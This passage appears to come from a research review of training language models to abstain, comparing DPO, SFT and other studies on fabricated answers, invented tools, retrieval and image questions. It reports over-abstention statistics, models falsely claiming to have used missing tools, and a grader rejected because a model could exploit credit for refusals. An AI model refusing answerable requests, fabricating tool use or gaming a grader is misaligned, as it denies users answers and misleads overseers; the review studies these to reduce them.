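| No DPO | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| Sampled wrong solutions | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| Generator with simpler reward | 44.2 | 36.6 | 25.7 |
| Plausible wrong solutions | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Plausible solutions were the only negatives that helped all three models, but by less than a point. The 2.03-point improvement in the paper's abstract matches a comparison with a weaker baseline, SFT on wrong reasoning, rather than with the model before DPO. Qwen2.5-7B's improvement came entirely from ARC, a set of science questions, where it gained 4.8 points. Its total over the other six benchmarks fell slightly.

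The more robust finding is that poorly chosen negatives can do real damage. Using sampled wrong solutions as negatives lowered the 3B model's score by more than four points. In a further test on the original Qwen2.5-7B, Di and colleagues removed the requirement that the generator's solutions be wrong, so some rejected solutions could be correct. The average on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 33.3 to 27.0, while the full method raised it only to 34.5. The loss from false negatives was about five times the gain from good negatives, which fits the experience with mislabelled passages in retrieval.

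Di and colleagues also used a language model to classify the errors. Sampled wrong solutions mostly contained faulty logic. The plausible ones more often had a false fact, theorem or definition inside an otherwise coherent argument, which makes them similar to near-miss fabrications. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of plausibility, because the plausible solutions came from a separate model trained to produce them, and the models could also have learned to recognise that generator's style.

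Every chosen response in this trial solves its problem, so the pairs include no example of how to respond to a problem the model can't solve. The benchmarks would also give a model no credit for abstaining on such a problem.

### When the model doesn't know the true answer

Di and colleagues used each model's own correct solutions, which avoided a risk that comes with true answers from other sources. Suppose a model has never seen that Mia Holdner's birthday is 1 April. It has no more basis for that date than for 2 April. Training it to say "1 April" rewards a true statement, but it may also teach the model to state dates it has no basis for.

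Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) provided the classic evidence in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They sorted questions by whether the model already knew the answer and used SFT to train it on both kinds. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly, and as it learned them it began to make mistakes about facts it had previously got right. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites related work in which models fine-tuned on widely known facts became more accurate than models fine-tuned on obscure ones.

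In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on newer models. They asked each question 20 times with varying examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as known if the model was always right and as unknown if it was never right. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on other facts it had known before training.

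| Training | Unknown facts learned | Other known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | None included | 95.8% |
| Known and unknown facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known and unknown facts, changing only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |

The timing also suggests that the unknown facts caused the drop in accuracy. In the first epoch or two, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the other known facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy fell by about 15 points only as the model began to learn the unknown facts. Training only the attention layers, which move information between words, prevented most of the loss because the model learned almost none of the unknown facts.

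Ordinary training data does less damage. SFT on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, lowered accuracy on known facts from 82.0% to 79.5%.

#### Guessing or interference

Researchers have offered different explanations for this loss. One is that SFT rewards an answer to every question, so the model learns to answer even when it doesn't know. Another is that new facts use up the model's limited storage. Kaplan and colleagues favour a third, interference, in which learning about one thing alters what the model has stored about similar things.

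They tested these by teaching the model which country each of many invented places is in. Some places had name-like labels, such as "Bergadena", made from parts of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes. If the cause were a learned habit of answering, both should do the same harm, because both train the model to answer questions about places it doesn't know. With a million new facts, the name-like labels reduced accuracy on known facts by 39 points, while random codes cost at most 4. Intermediate labels, with random pieces in place of part of the name, had intermediate effects when the model learned 10,000 facts:

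| Label for the invented place | Similarity to real cities inside the model | Loss on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two random pieces | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one random piece | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. Each subject has an internal vector, called a key, that retrieves its answer. A training step that links Bergadena to Greece also changes the score of "Greece" for Milan, by

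change = step size × answer term × overlap between the keys for Bergadena and Milan.

The answer term measures how strongly the step favours Greece. Milan is almost unaffected when there is little overlap, but the changes from many overlapping names add up until a wrong country overtakes Italy. If birthdays work the same way, teaching a model about thousands of obscure people could damage what it knows about others with similar names.

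A remedy called self-distillation supports this account. It penalizes the model when its output probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy saved after one round of training on known facts. With this penalty, the model still learned nearly all the new facts but lost only about 2 points on the old ones. Penalizing changes to the model's weights didn't have this effect.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that errors increased most when every example of one type of fact was new, not when the overall share of new facts was highest. Learning the new facts weakened the model's attention to the person or thing in the question, and adding a few known facts late in training largely restored it. A dataset in which every birthday is new to the model would be a bad case, even if most of its other facts were familiar.

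#### What this means for preference pairs

The results from random codes show that a habit of answering isn't the main cause of the forgetting, but the habit could still exist and do harm. Kaplan and colleagues measured errors only on questions the model could answer before training, so a model that had also learned to give a birthday for any stranger would score the same. To detect the habit, they would have needed to ask questions the model had never been able to answer and count how often it abstained before and after training.

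These experiments also used SFT. DPO might teach fewer new facts because it only trains the model to make the true answer more likely relative to the fabrication. But if the loss includes an SFT term, as ORPO's does, a pair whose preferred answer is a birthday the model doesn't know also trains the model directly to produce that birthday.

This risk varies among the trials in this section. HaluCheck's prompts included background text, and a programmer's file often contains much of what a model needs to complete a line, so in both cases the model could have a basis for the true answer without remembering it. The risk is greatest for F-DPO, because Chaduvula and colleagues took their true answers from an existing collection and didn't check what each model knew.

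A developer can reduce the risk by keeping only the questions that the model sometimes answers correctly. But this would remove the question about Holdner's birthday from the training data, along with the other questions on which the model most needs to learn to abstain.

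## Trials that pair a fabrication with an abstention

A question about Mia Holdner's birthday can stay in the training data if the preferred response is "I don't know" instead of the true date. Since 2024, several groups have trained models on pairs in which an abstention is preferred to a fabrication. Their results show how much abstention the training produces and how many correct answers are lost, but show much less about whether the kind of fabrication matters.

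### The first "I don't know" pairs

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, built preference pairs for Llama-2-7b-chat from TriviaQA questions. They sampled ten answers to each question and counted it as known only if all ten were right. They then ran SFT on half of the questions and sampled the resulting model's answers to the other half to make the pairs. For unknown questions, they labeled an abstention as preferred to one of the model's wrong answers, and for known questions, they labeled a correct answer as preferred to an abstention.

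By this definition, the model knew 45% of the test questions. The table gives percentages of all test questions.

| Training | Correct answers | Abstentions on unknown questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only an instruction to admit ignorance | 37.4 | 29.6 | 66.9 |
| SFT | 28.6 | 46.2 | 74.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 39.3 | 38.6 | 77.9 |

SFT alone made the model too cautious. It gave wrong answers to only 6% of the questions, but it declined 43% of those it knew. DPO restored many correct answers, and the model also answered more questions it didn't know. Its abstention rate on unknown questions fell from 84% after SFT to 70% after DPO, even though DPO added fabrications as negatives. The pairs that penalised needless abstention probably caused this drop, but no run left them out. On real Google queries, where the model knew fewer answers, DPO's total was lower than SFT's, at 66.5 against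 69.9.

The definition of "known" also encourages caution. A question that the model answers correctly nine times in ten counts as unknown, so training favours abstaining on it. Under the scoring rule that subtracts L points for a wrong answer, abstaining at 90% confidence makes sense only if L is at least 9.

Cheng and colleagues added a small SFT term to the DPO loss, which raised the total from 66.1 to 77.9. Without this term, the model sometimes failed to produce the standard abstention sentence. The scoring program looked for that sentence, so some of the apparent failures may have been abstentions worded differently. When they counted a question as known if half of the answers were right, the SFT term slightly lowered the total.

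The fabrications in this trial were on-policy, and no run replaced them with near misses or crude falsehoods. Trust-Align, another method from 2024, trained models that answer from retrieved passages. According to *Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025), it taught them to decline when the passages didn't help, regardless of what the models themselves knew.

### Inventing a missing tool

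Abstention is easier to label when an agent lacks a tool, because the developer can check the list of tools in the prompt. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote two requests for each of 296 tools that could not be fulfilled without it. They tested the agent with no tools, and then with only an irrelevant "distractor", such as a calculator for a question about the weather. When a user asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find a restaurant's address with a tool it didn't have, it replied that it had used the tool and gave an address on "Delicious St, Foodville". A second language model judged the replies and counted such fabrications.

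Yin and colleagues then trained this model with reinforcement learning on tasks that require tools. They used ReCall, a method in which the model writes out its reasoning before it calls a tool. The table also includes their two attempts to repair the damage.

| Model | Invention with no tool | Invention with a distractor | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
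| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with written reasoning (ReCall-7B) | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| ReCall-7B with an instruction not to use missing tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| ReCall-7B after DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

They link the increase to reasoning, because the two training runs differed only in whether the model had to reason in writing. But the model that reasoned also learned the task much better, so a stronger habit of calling tools could be part of the cause. Reinforcement learning on school mathematics, with no tools, also increased invention, so that habit isn't the whole cause. The model's general ability to follow instructions barely changed.

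ReCall-7B is an extreme case to repair. Reasoning versions of other models also invented tools more often than the non-reasoning versions, but the best models did so much less often than ReCall-7B. With no tool available, the rate was 17.6% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 10.8% for DeepSeek-V3. For Kimi-K2, it was 4.4% with reasoning and 1.0% without.

The DPO pairs covered both fabrication and needless abstention. When the necessary tool was missing, the chosen response stated that it was missing, and the rejected one contained a fabricated tool and output. When the tool was available, the chosen response called it, and the rejected one declined the request.

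DPO reversed a little over 60% of the rise in invention on both tests, but it also lost almost half of the gain in reward. The DPO model still invented tools more often than the original model had. Stopping the reinforcement learning earlier might have been just as effective. Yin and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 100 steps, so they could have compared the DPO model with a copy that had a reward of 0.34, but they don't report this comparison.

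It is also unclear how much of the lost reward came from over-abstention. The agent earns this reward on tasks for which it has the right tools, so a lower score could mean that it declined more often or used the tools less well. Yin and colleagues attribute the loss to greater caution, but they do not report needless refusals separately.

The trial used only one set of DPO pairs, so it can't show which fabrications make good negatives. No run compared crude fabrications, such as an address in Foodville, with near misses, such as a real street in the right town. It is also unclear from the description of the pairs whether ReCall-7B produced the rejected responses.

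### When the model or the passages may have the answer

A model in a retrieval system can answer from its own memory or from the passages that a search returns. Developers often train such models to cope with irrelevant passages, but this training can teach the models to answer every question. Two of the three models that Sun and colleagues started from never abstained on the test questions.

Their method, Divide-Then-Align, first checks whether the model knows the answer and whether the passages provide it. For the first check, they sampled several answers from the model without passages and counted the question as known if enough were right. For the second, GPT-4o judged whether the passages contained or implied the answer, and it agreed with a majority of human annotators on 93% of a sample. The two checks divide the questions into four groups, shown here with Mia Holdner's birthday as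 the example.

| Does the model know it? | Do the passages give it? | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "1 April." | "I don't know." |
| Yes | No | "1 April." | "I don't know", or a wrong date given after reading the passages |
| No | Yes | "1 April." | "I don't know", or a wrong date given with or without the passages |
| No | No | "I don't know." | A wrong date given with or without the passages, or "1 April." |

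In the bottom row, even the true date is the rejected answer. Sun and colleagues reason that rewarding a correct answer without evidence would encourage speculation. An error in the labels would therefore teach a model that knows the date to withhold it.

They trained with the DPO loss, an SFT term, and a third term that rewards the model for identifying which of the four groups a question belongs to. The next table converts the published rates for RAAT, a retrieval model based on Llama-2-7B, into outcomes per 100 test questions. About 34 of those questions could not be answered from either source.

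| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained, neither source had the answer | Abstained, a source had the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAAT before training | 46 | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| Full method | 42 | 22 | 22 | 14 |
| Without the DPO loss | 26 | 12 | 27 | 35 |
| Without the SFT term | 36 | 63 | 1 | 0 |
| Without wrong answers as negatives | 45 | 39 | 13 | 3 |

The full method prevented 32 wrong answers and lost only 4 correct ones. It abstained on 14 questions that at least one source could answer, but RAAT would probably have got most of these wrong, since so few correct answers were lost. On questions that neither source could answer, the full method abstained 65% of the time, while a simpler safeguard, abstaining when repeated answers disagreed, did so only 16% of the time. The method also worked on the two larger models, which abstained on 57% and 68% of these questions after training.

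The model almost never abstained when trained without the SFT term, and it abstained on more than half of the questions with an available answer when trained without the DPO loss. So the model seems to have learned abstention mainly from the SFT term, while the preference pairs made it more selective. Cheng and colleagues' results fit this pattern.

Which version is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a one-point penalty, the full method scores about 20 points per 100 questions and the version without DPO about 13. With a three-point penalty, they score about −24 and −11, so the version without DPO, which is more cautious, does better.

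#### What removing the wrong answers shows

The bottom row of the results comes closest to testing the fabrications. When Sun and colleagues removed wrong answers from the rejected responses, the model abstained on 38.5% of unanswerable questions, down from 65.0%. The removal left only the true answer on the rejected side of the pairs that preferred an abstention. The drop suggests that the model's own errors helped it learn to abstain, but no run replaced those errors with near misses, so it doesn't show whether near misses would have helped more or less.

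The change could also have come from the balance of the data. Sun and colleagues varied the share of training examples in which the preferred response was an abstention:

| Examples that prefer abstention | Abstained when neither source had the answer | Correct when a source had the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 73.2% |
| 30% | 31.9% | 70.9% |
| 50% | 43.0% | 71.3% |
| 70% (full method) | 65.0% | 63.7% |
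| 90% | 65.7% | 43.4% |

At 50%, the model abstained on 43% of the unanswerable questions and still answered slightly more of the others correctly than before training. The results were similar when the wrong answers were removed, with the model abstaining on 38.5% of the unanswerable questions and answering 68.5% of the others correctly. Removing the wrong answers also changed the pairs for the other groups, so part of its effect may have come from making abstention pairs less prominent.

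Checking only one source also made results worse. Sun and colleagues count both correct answers and justified abstentions as accurate. Accuracy fell from 64.1% to 58.9% when they labelled questions by the passages alone, as in Trust-Align, and to 45.8% when they used only the model's own knowledge. Cheng and colleagues also label questions by the model's knowledge alone, but their models had no passages to read.

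Sun and colleagues describe a training set of 10,000 pairs, but their headline scores match those from their run with 5,000. The larger set lowered accuracy to 56.2%, which they suggest is because the extra pairs were noisier. The match also implies that they compared settings on the test questions, and choosing the best setting that way would slightly inflate the headline results.

### Questions that an image can't answer

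*MoHoBench* (2025) tests models on questions that can't be answered from an image, such as what event some dogs in formal dress are attending. On average, the 28 models abstained on only 21.3% of these questions. Its training experiment used 5,000 pairs in which the chosen response explained why the question was unanswerable and the rejected response was a real attempt to answer it by one of several large models. To discourage excessive abstention, the experiment also used 5,000 pairs from RLHF-V, an existing preference dataset for image models.

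Some of the rejected attempts were probably not fabrications, because the questions include matters of opinion, such as whether a lone giraffe prompts reflection on humanity's search for belonging. An answer to that may be speculative, but it isn't false the way a wrong birthday is.

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, compared four training methods on 900 questions from this benchmark. They used 10,000 training examples, so they may have followed the *MoHoBench* recipe. One of the methods, SimPO, is similar to DPO but needs no frozen copy of the model. The table gives the percentage of responses that abstained and, in parentheses, the percentage that mixed a refusal with an attempted answer.

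| Model | Untrained | SFT | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9 (1.8) | 87.7 (27.9) | 83.9 (33.2) | 40.4 (2.1) | 20.0 (2.8) |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6 (1.6) | 90.3 (17.1) | 87.3 (13.4) | 31.1 (1.0) | 27.7 (1.7) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 (2.4) | 94.9 (17.7) | 94.2 (22.3) | 88.7 (24.1) | 38.9 (2.6) |

SFT produced the most abstention on all three models, although it uses no rejected responses. ORPO, whose loss includes an SFT term, came close. DPO had a large effect only on the Qwen model. For InternVL3-8B, instructing the untrained model to decline when the image lacked evidence raised abstention to 65.4%, about twice the rate after DPO.

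The high abstention rates also include some confused responses. After ORPO, about a third of InternVL3-2B's responses both refused and attempted an answer. A user who asks about the dogs might be told that the question can't be answered from the image and then get a guess about a costume party. Suresh and colleagues repeated the comparison without these mixed responses and still found large increases in abstention, so they don't explain the main result.

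DPO had worked much better on earlier InternVL models. *MoHoBench* reports that it raised abstention from about 9% to 79.8% on a 2-billion-parameter model and to 95.5% on an 8-billion-parameter one, on questions about images from a different source. The models, test questions and judges all differed, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of them. Because DPO can produce 31% abstention in one trial and 96% in another, comparing results across trials can't show which fabrications work better.

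Neither trial tested over-abstention well. None of the models that Suresh and colleagues trained refused any of 176 requests to explain what was in an image. This rules out blanket refusal, but describing an image is much easier than deciding whether a particular question about it has an answer. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge having no matched answerable questions. Accuracy on MMMU, a broad exam with images, changed by about two points at most.

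A more worrying result in *MoHoBench* comes from the test with images from a different source, where DPO raised a Qwen model's abstention rate to 99.9% and cut its MMMU score from 50.9% to 17.0%. Random guessing would do better on this mostly multiple-choice exam, so the model may have been declining questions or giving answers in the wrong format. SimPO raised abstention almost as much, to 98.5%, without lowering the MMMU score.

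Here too, no run varied the kind of rejected answer while keeping the abstention the same. But the comparisons between losses suggest that much of the abstention can come from training directly on the chosen responses.

### The missing controlled experiment

An experiment to isolate the effect of near misses would keep the questions, abstentions and training method fixed and change only the rejected fabrications. None of the trials above did this. Yin and colleagues used one set of invented tools, while the other trials used errors made by the trained model or by other models.

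The developer would sample many answers from one model to each of a large set of factual questions, then keep the questions the model nearly always gets right (known) and those it never gets right (unknown). Every version of the training data would contain the same pairs for the known questions, with a correct answer preferred to "I don't know". For the unknown questions, every version would use the same abstention as the preferred answer, but each would use a different kind of wrong answer as the rejected one.

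A near miss can differ from other fabrications in how close it is to the truth and in how likely the model is to generate it, so the experiment should vary these separately. Suppose again that a model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.05 when asked for Holdner's birthday. The last column below shows the probability of "I don't know" after one large DPO step in the simplified model with independent logits.

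| Rejected date | Close to 1 April? | Starting probability | "I don't know" after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Yes | 0.400 | 0.163 |
| 17 September | No | 0.300 | 0.152 |
| 3 April | Yes | 0.001 | 0.125 |
| 23 November | No | 0.001 | 0.125 |

In this calculation, only the starting probability matters, so rejecting 3 April has the same effect on abstention as rejecting 23 November. In a real model, lowering the probability of one date can also lower the probability of similar dates, so closeness to the truth might matter.

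Three further versions would help explain the result. One would reject an impossible date, such as the 45th of April. Another would reject the true date, as Divide-Then-Align sometimes does. If rejecting the true date taught abstention just as well as rejecting 2 April, it would not matter whether the rejected answer was false, and the model would be learning not to give a date at all. The third would use SFT on the same abstentions and correct answers, to show whether rejected responses add anything.

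The rejected answers should have the same length and style in every version, so that accidental clues don't determine the outcome. Each version also needs equal tuning of β and the learning rate, and several training runs with different random seeds. The whole comparison is worth running both with and without an SFT term, because a strong one could hide differences between the fabrications.

The test should include known questions, unknown questions and questions that the model sometimes gets right. For each group, the developer would count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Another set should cover a different type of fact, such as birthplaces after training on birthdays, to see whether the behaviour carries over. Tracking the probabilities of the chosen, rejected and true answers during training would show any likelihood displacement.

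One version could appear better at preventing fabrications simply because it abstains more. To correct for this, the developer could train each version with several proportions of abstention pairs, as Sun and colleagues did, and then compare how many wrong answers the versions give when they give the same number of correct ones.

The test must also be large enough. If two versions each give wrong answers to about 20% of 900 questions, the difference between them has to be nearly four percentage points to stand out from sampling error. With 5,000 questions, about 1.6 points would be enough. (Both figures treat the two sets of results as independent, so comparing the versions question by question could detect smaller differences.)

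Near misses would be worth the effort of generating and checking if training on them led to fewer wrong answers than training on equally probable distant errors, with no loss of correct answers. If only an error's probability before training mattered, developers could sample wrong answers from the model itself and skip the edits.

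## Near-miss questions and evidence that call for abstention

A near miss can also appear in the input. Suppose a newspaper notice reads "Mia Holdner was born in Leeds on 1 April." The notice answers "Where was Mia Holdner born?" but not "Where was Max Holdner born?" If the model is supposed to answer only from the notice, it should abstain on the question about Max, and SFT can teach this directly.

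The question about Max is harder to decline than one about coffee prices because it closely resembles a question the model should answer. Making a fabricated answer a nearer miss doesn't make the decision to abstain harder, so hard negatives are more likely to help as questions than as fabricated answers. Hard cases make a large difference in testing, but the evidence on whether training needs them is mixed.

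### Questions that the text almost answers

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, the best-known collection of such questions. The original SQuAD contained questions that a Wikipedia paragraph answers. For the new version, crowdworkers wrote more than 50,000 questions that the paragraph doesn't answer. Each new question had to be about things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 whaling treaty and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A crowdworker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty, with the Bald Eagle Protection Act as the plausible wrong answer.

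A strong system that scored 86 on the original questions scored only 66 on the new set. But *What Do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (Sen and Saffari, 2020) found that the crowdworkers' questions containing words such as "never" were usually unanswerable, so a model could abstain whenever it saw such a word. *Do We Know What We Don't Know?* (Sulem, Hay and Roth, 2021) found that training on the near misses in SQuAD 2.0 did not teach a system to decline simpler questions from another source. The system failed even when the text contained nothing of the right type, such as when the question was about a person and the text named nobody.

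Language models can now write unanswerable questions in place of crowdworkers. In *InSight-doc*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long documents by zooming in on page images. To make unanswerable questions, they gave GPT-5-nano an answerable question, its answer and the relevant pages, and had it change a small detail, such as an entity, a number or a date, so that the document would no longer support an answer. The instructions ruled out nonsensical questions and questions about missing pages.

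Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then checked each new question against a wider range of pages from the same document. The table applies its categories to the invented notice about Mia Holdner.

| Altered question | Verdict | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| "Where was Max Holdner born?" | The document lacks the evidence | Yes |
| "Which girl was born in Leeds on 2 April?" | The question doesn't match the document | Yes |
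| "When was Mia Holdner born?" | Still answerable | No |
| "In which country is Leeds?" | Answerable from general knowledge | No |
| "How many Leeds was Mia Holdner born?" | Malformed | No |

The checker also wrote the target response, a short statement that the evidence is insufficient. This procedure supplied 3,196 SFT examples (86% of the unanswerable ones) and another 4,341 questions for reinforcement learning. Some labels may still be wrong, because an answer could appear on a page outside the range the checker was given.

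Li and colleagues took several steps to keep the model from abstaining too often. They sampled unanswerable questions only 14% of the time during reinforcement learning, although these made up 45% of the data. They added 2,176 answerable multiple-choice questions in which "not enough information" was a wrong option. They also rejected a version of their automatic grader that sometimes gave credit for refusing an answerable question, since the model could have learned to exploit it.

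The trained model became much better at recognising unanswerable questions. With low-resolution pages, its F1 on these questions rose from 44.5 to 69.1 on the DUDE benchmark and from 48.5 to 74.4 on MMLongBench-Doc. Its accuracy across four document benchmarks also rose, from 50.5% to 66.9%, so it wasn't simply declining more often. The altered questions may account for only part of the improvement, because the training data also included naturally unanswerable questions from DUDE, and the model learned to zoom in on evidence at the same time. No run left out the altered questions, so their separate effect is unknown.

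### Passages that look relevant

A developer can also keep the question the same and change the evidence. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, started with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a passage that supports the answer. For each question, they removed the supporting passage and all others on the same topic, then filled the context with ten passages chosen in one of five ways. Four open models with 14 billion to 744 billion parameters answered every question from these passages.

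| How the passages were chosen | Responses that abstained |
|---|---|
| At random | 95.0% |
| GloVe, an older method based on word vectors | 90.0% |
| Contriever, a dense retriever | 76.8% |
| BM25, which matches keywords | 74.0% |
| Nomic, a modern embedding model | 73.8% |

Every row used the same questions and models. The models attempted an answer 5% of the time on random passages and 26% of the time on passages from BM25 or Nomic. A developer who tested only on random passages would underestimate by a factor of about five how often the models fail to abstain. Real retrieval systems return the most relevant-looking passages they can find, so the lower abstention rates are more realistic.

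Part of the gap could come from mislabeled cases. Franzone and colleagues counted every attempt to answer as a failure when the supporting passage was missing. Removing the whole topic makes it unlikely that another passage contains the answer, but if one does, a good retriever is more likely than random selection to find it. An answer based on that passage would be correct but counted as a failure.

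Distracting passages can cause over-abstention too. When the context contained only the supporting passage, the models attempted an answer 81.2% of the time. Adding nine random passages lowered this to 78.5%, and adding nine from GloVe lowered it to 70.2%. The share of answers that were fully correct, complete and supported fell from 67.2% with the supporting passage alone to 54.5% with the GloVe passages. Franzone and colleagues attribute most of this decline to worse answers, but their figures suggest that most of it came from fewer attempts. The models easily dismissed the GloVe passages when the answer was missing, but these passages made it hardest to find when it was present. A test of abstention therefore needs hard distractors both when the context contains the answer and when it doesn't.

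### Whether training needs hard cases

These results concern testing. A developer can find out whether training needs hard cases only by changing the negatives, keeping everything else the same, and retraining. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) did this in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* for models that answer questions about images. These models often answer as if they had seen the relevant image when they were shown a blank or unrelated one, a failure known as a mirage.

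Their training set contains 3,000 questions from ten domains, including chest X-rays, scanned documents and video frames. Each question appears four times:

| Image | Target response |
|---|---|
| The correct image | The answer |
| A black image | A statement that the image is blank |
| A wrong image from the same domain | A statement that the image doesn't show what the question asks about |
| A wrong image from another domain | The same statement |

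For a question about a chest X-ray, the hard negative would be another patient's chest X-ray, and an easy one might be a photograph of a shop sign. The full method first trains the model to match questions with their images and then applies SFT to these examples. Across 15 runs on ten base models, it cut the mirage rate from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%.

The ablations use SFT alone on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They measure mirage rates on 500 questions, each shown with a blank image and two wrong ones. The last column gives the percentage of these questions on which the model abstained despite having the correct image.

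| Training examples | All mirages | Blank | Same domain | Other domain | Needless abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7 | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
| Correct images only | 96.4 | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Correct and blank | 61.1 | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
| Correct and same-domain | 30.9 | 62.4 | 25.4 | 5.0 | 10.8 |
| Correct and other-domain | 41.1 | 67.8 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
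| Correct and both kinds of wrong image | 12.8 | 21.8 | 15.0 | 1.6 | 26.4 |
| All four kinds | 6.1 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |
| Correct, blank and two random images | 5.8 | 0.0 | 16.2 | 1.2 | 24.0 |
| Correct images, with generic refusals | 77.3 | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 0.4 |

#### Random images

The most direct test of hard negatives compares the run on all four kinds with a run in which Ahmed and colleagues replaced both wrong images with random images from the training set. The model from the random run did just as well on wrong images from the same domain, with a mirage rate of 16.2% against 17.0% (95% interval for the difference: −3.4 to 1.8 points).

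They repeated both runs with two other random seeds. The first row below shows seed 2, the seed used in the table above.

| Seed | Mirages, structured images | Mirages, random images | Needless abstention, structured | Needless abstention, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 14.3 | 5.0 | 3.2 |

On seeds 1 and 3, structured images did slightly better, and the intervals for the difference exclude zero. Both differences are under two points, within the five-point band that Ahmed and colleagues fixed in advance as too small to matter. They are also much smaller than the differences between seeds. On seed 3, the random run had more mirages but fewer needless abstentions, which may only reflect a slightly greater tendency to answer. Structured images had no consistent advantage in accuracy on correct images either. They were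 3.4 points better on seed 2 and 1.2 points worse on each of the others.

This is good evidence that most of the wrong images don't need to be hard. It doesn't show that training works without any hard ones, because about 15% of the random images came from the same domain as the question. The random set had two images for each of 3,000 questions, so nearly 900 were same-domain, compared with 3,000 in the structured set.

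Other rows of the ablation suggest that same-domain images could matter. A model trained on correct and other-domain images had a mirage rate of 47.8% on same-domain images, and replacing the other-domain training images with same-domain ones lowered it to 25.4%. But neither run included blanks, and only half of their examples called for abstention, compared with three quarters in the random run. A run with correct images, blanks and two other-domain images would have settled this, but Ahmed and colleagues don't report one.

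#### Generic refusals

For the generic refusal run, Ahmed and colleagues kept the correct images and added questions that no image could answer, such as who took the picture. The model learned to decline these questions but still had a mirage rate of 77.3%. It declined much more often in the three document domains, where the test questions resembled the unanswerable ones, which suggests it was reacting to the wording. All 9,000 refusal examples came from 36 question templates, so a more varied set might have worked better.

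Another run used an existing dataset, LRV-Instruction, in which half of the examples make false assumptions about a correct image, and the mirage rate also stayed high, at 73.9%. Training the model to reject questions with false assumptions didn't teach it to reject reasonable questions paired with the wrong image. Methods that only alter questions, such as InSight-doc, may therefore produce models that still answer when given the wrong document.

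Both runs appear worse than the original model partly because SFT changed its response style. The judge, GPT-5.5, read a caption of the image the model had seen and didn't count a response as a mirage if it described that image correctly. The original model often wrote long replies that included such a description, while SFT taught it to give short answers. Just instructing the original model to answer directly raised its mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. The run on correct images alone, at 96.4%, is therefore a fairer baseline. Compared with that run, generic refusals helped somewhat, but much less than blank and wrong images.

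The model still had trouble rejecting similar images, whichever wrong images it had trained on. On a separate test set, one run of the full method had a mirage rate of 1.8% on the third of wrong images that were least similar to the correct image, and 37.5% on the most similar third. Most of this gap comes from differences between domains, since chest X-rays all look much alike. Even so, a test with only random images would have missed most of the remaining mirages.

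#### A medical filter that did need hard negatives

Shankar, Wong and colleagues reached a different result in *Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025). They used a small network to screen questions before they reach a language model. It gives each question a score, called its energy, and the system abstains if the score is too high. The questions it should accept came from guidelines on obstetrics and gynaecology. A language model created the hard negatives by moving these questions to other specialties, for instance by changing "uterus" to "prostate". The easy negatives came from general medical exams and SQuAD.

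The test measured AUROC, here the chance that an out-of-scope question gets a higher energy than an in-scope one. On a mixture of hard and easy questions, AUROC was 0.970 after training on every kind of negative and 0.787 after training on easy ones only. If half of the mixture was hard and the network separated the easy half almost perfectly, 0.787 implies an AUROC of less than 0.6 on the hard half, slightly better than guessing. Leaving out the easy negatives was nearly as harmful, with an AUROC of 0.803. A network trained only on hard negatives failed on easy questions, much as the system trained on SQuAD 2.0 had. These results suggest that particular types of negative are essential for handling hard cases, although the paper's abstract describes them as not essential.

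The same rewriting process produced the hard training questions and the hard test questions, so the network may have learned to recognise rewritten text. That would make the benefit of training on the hard questions look larger than it is.

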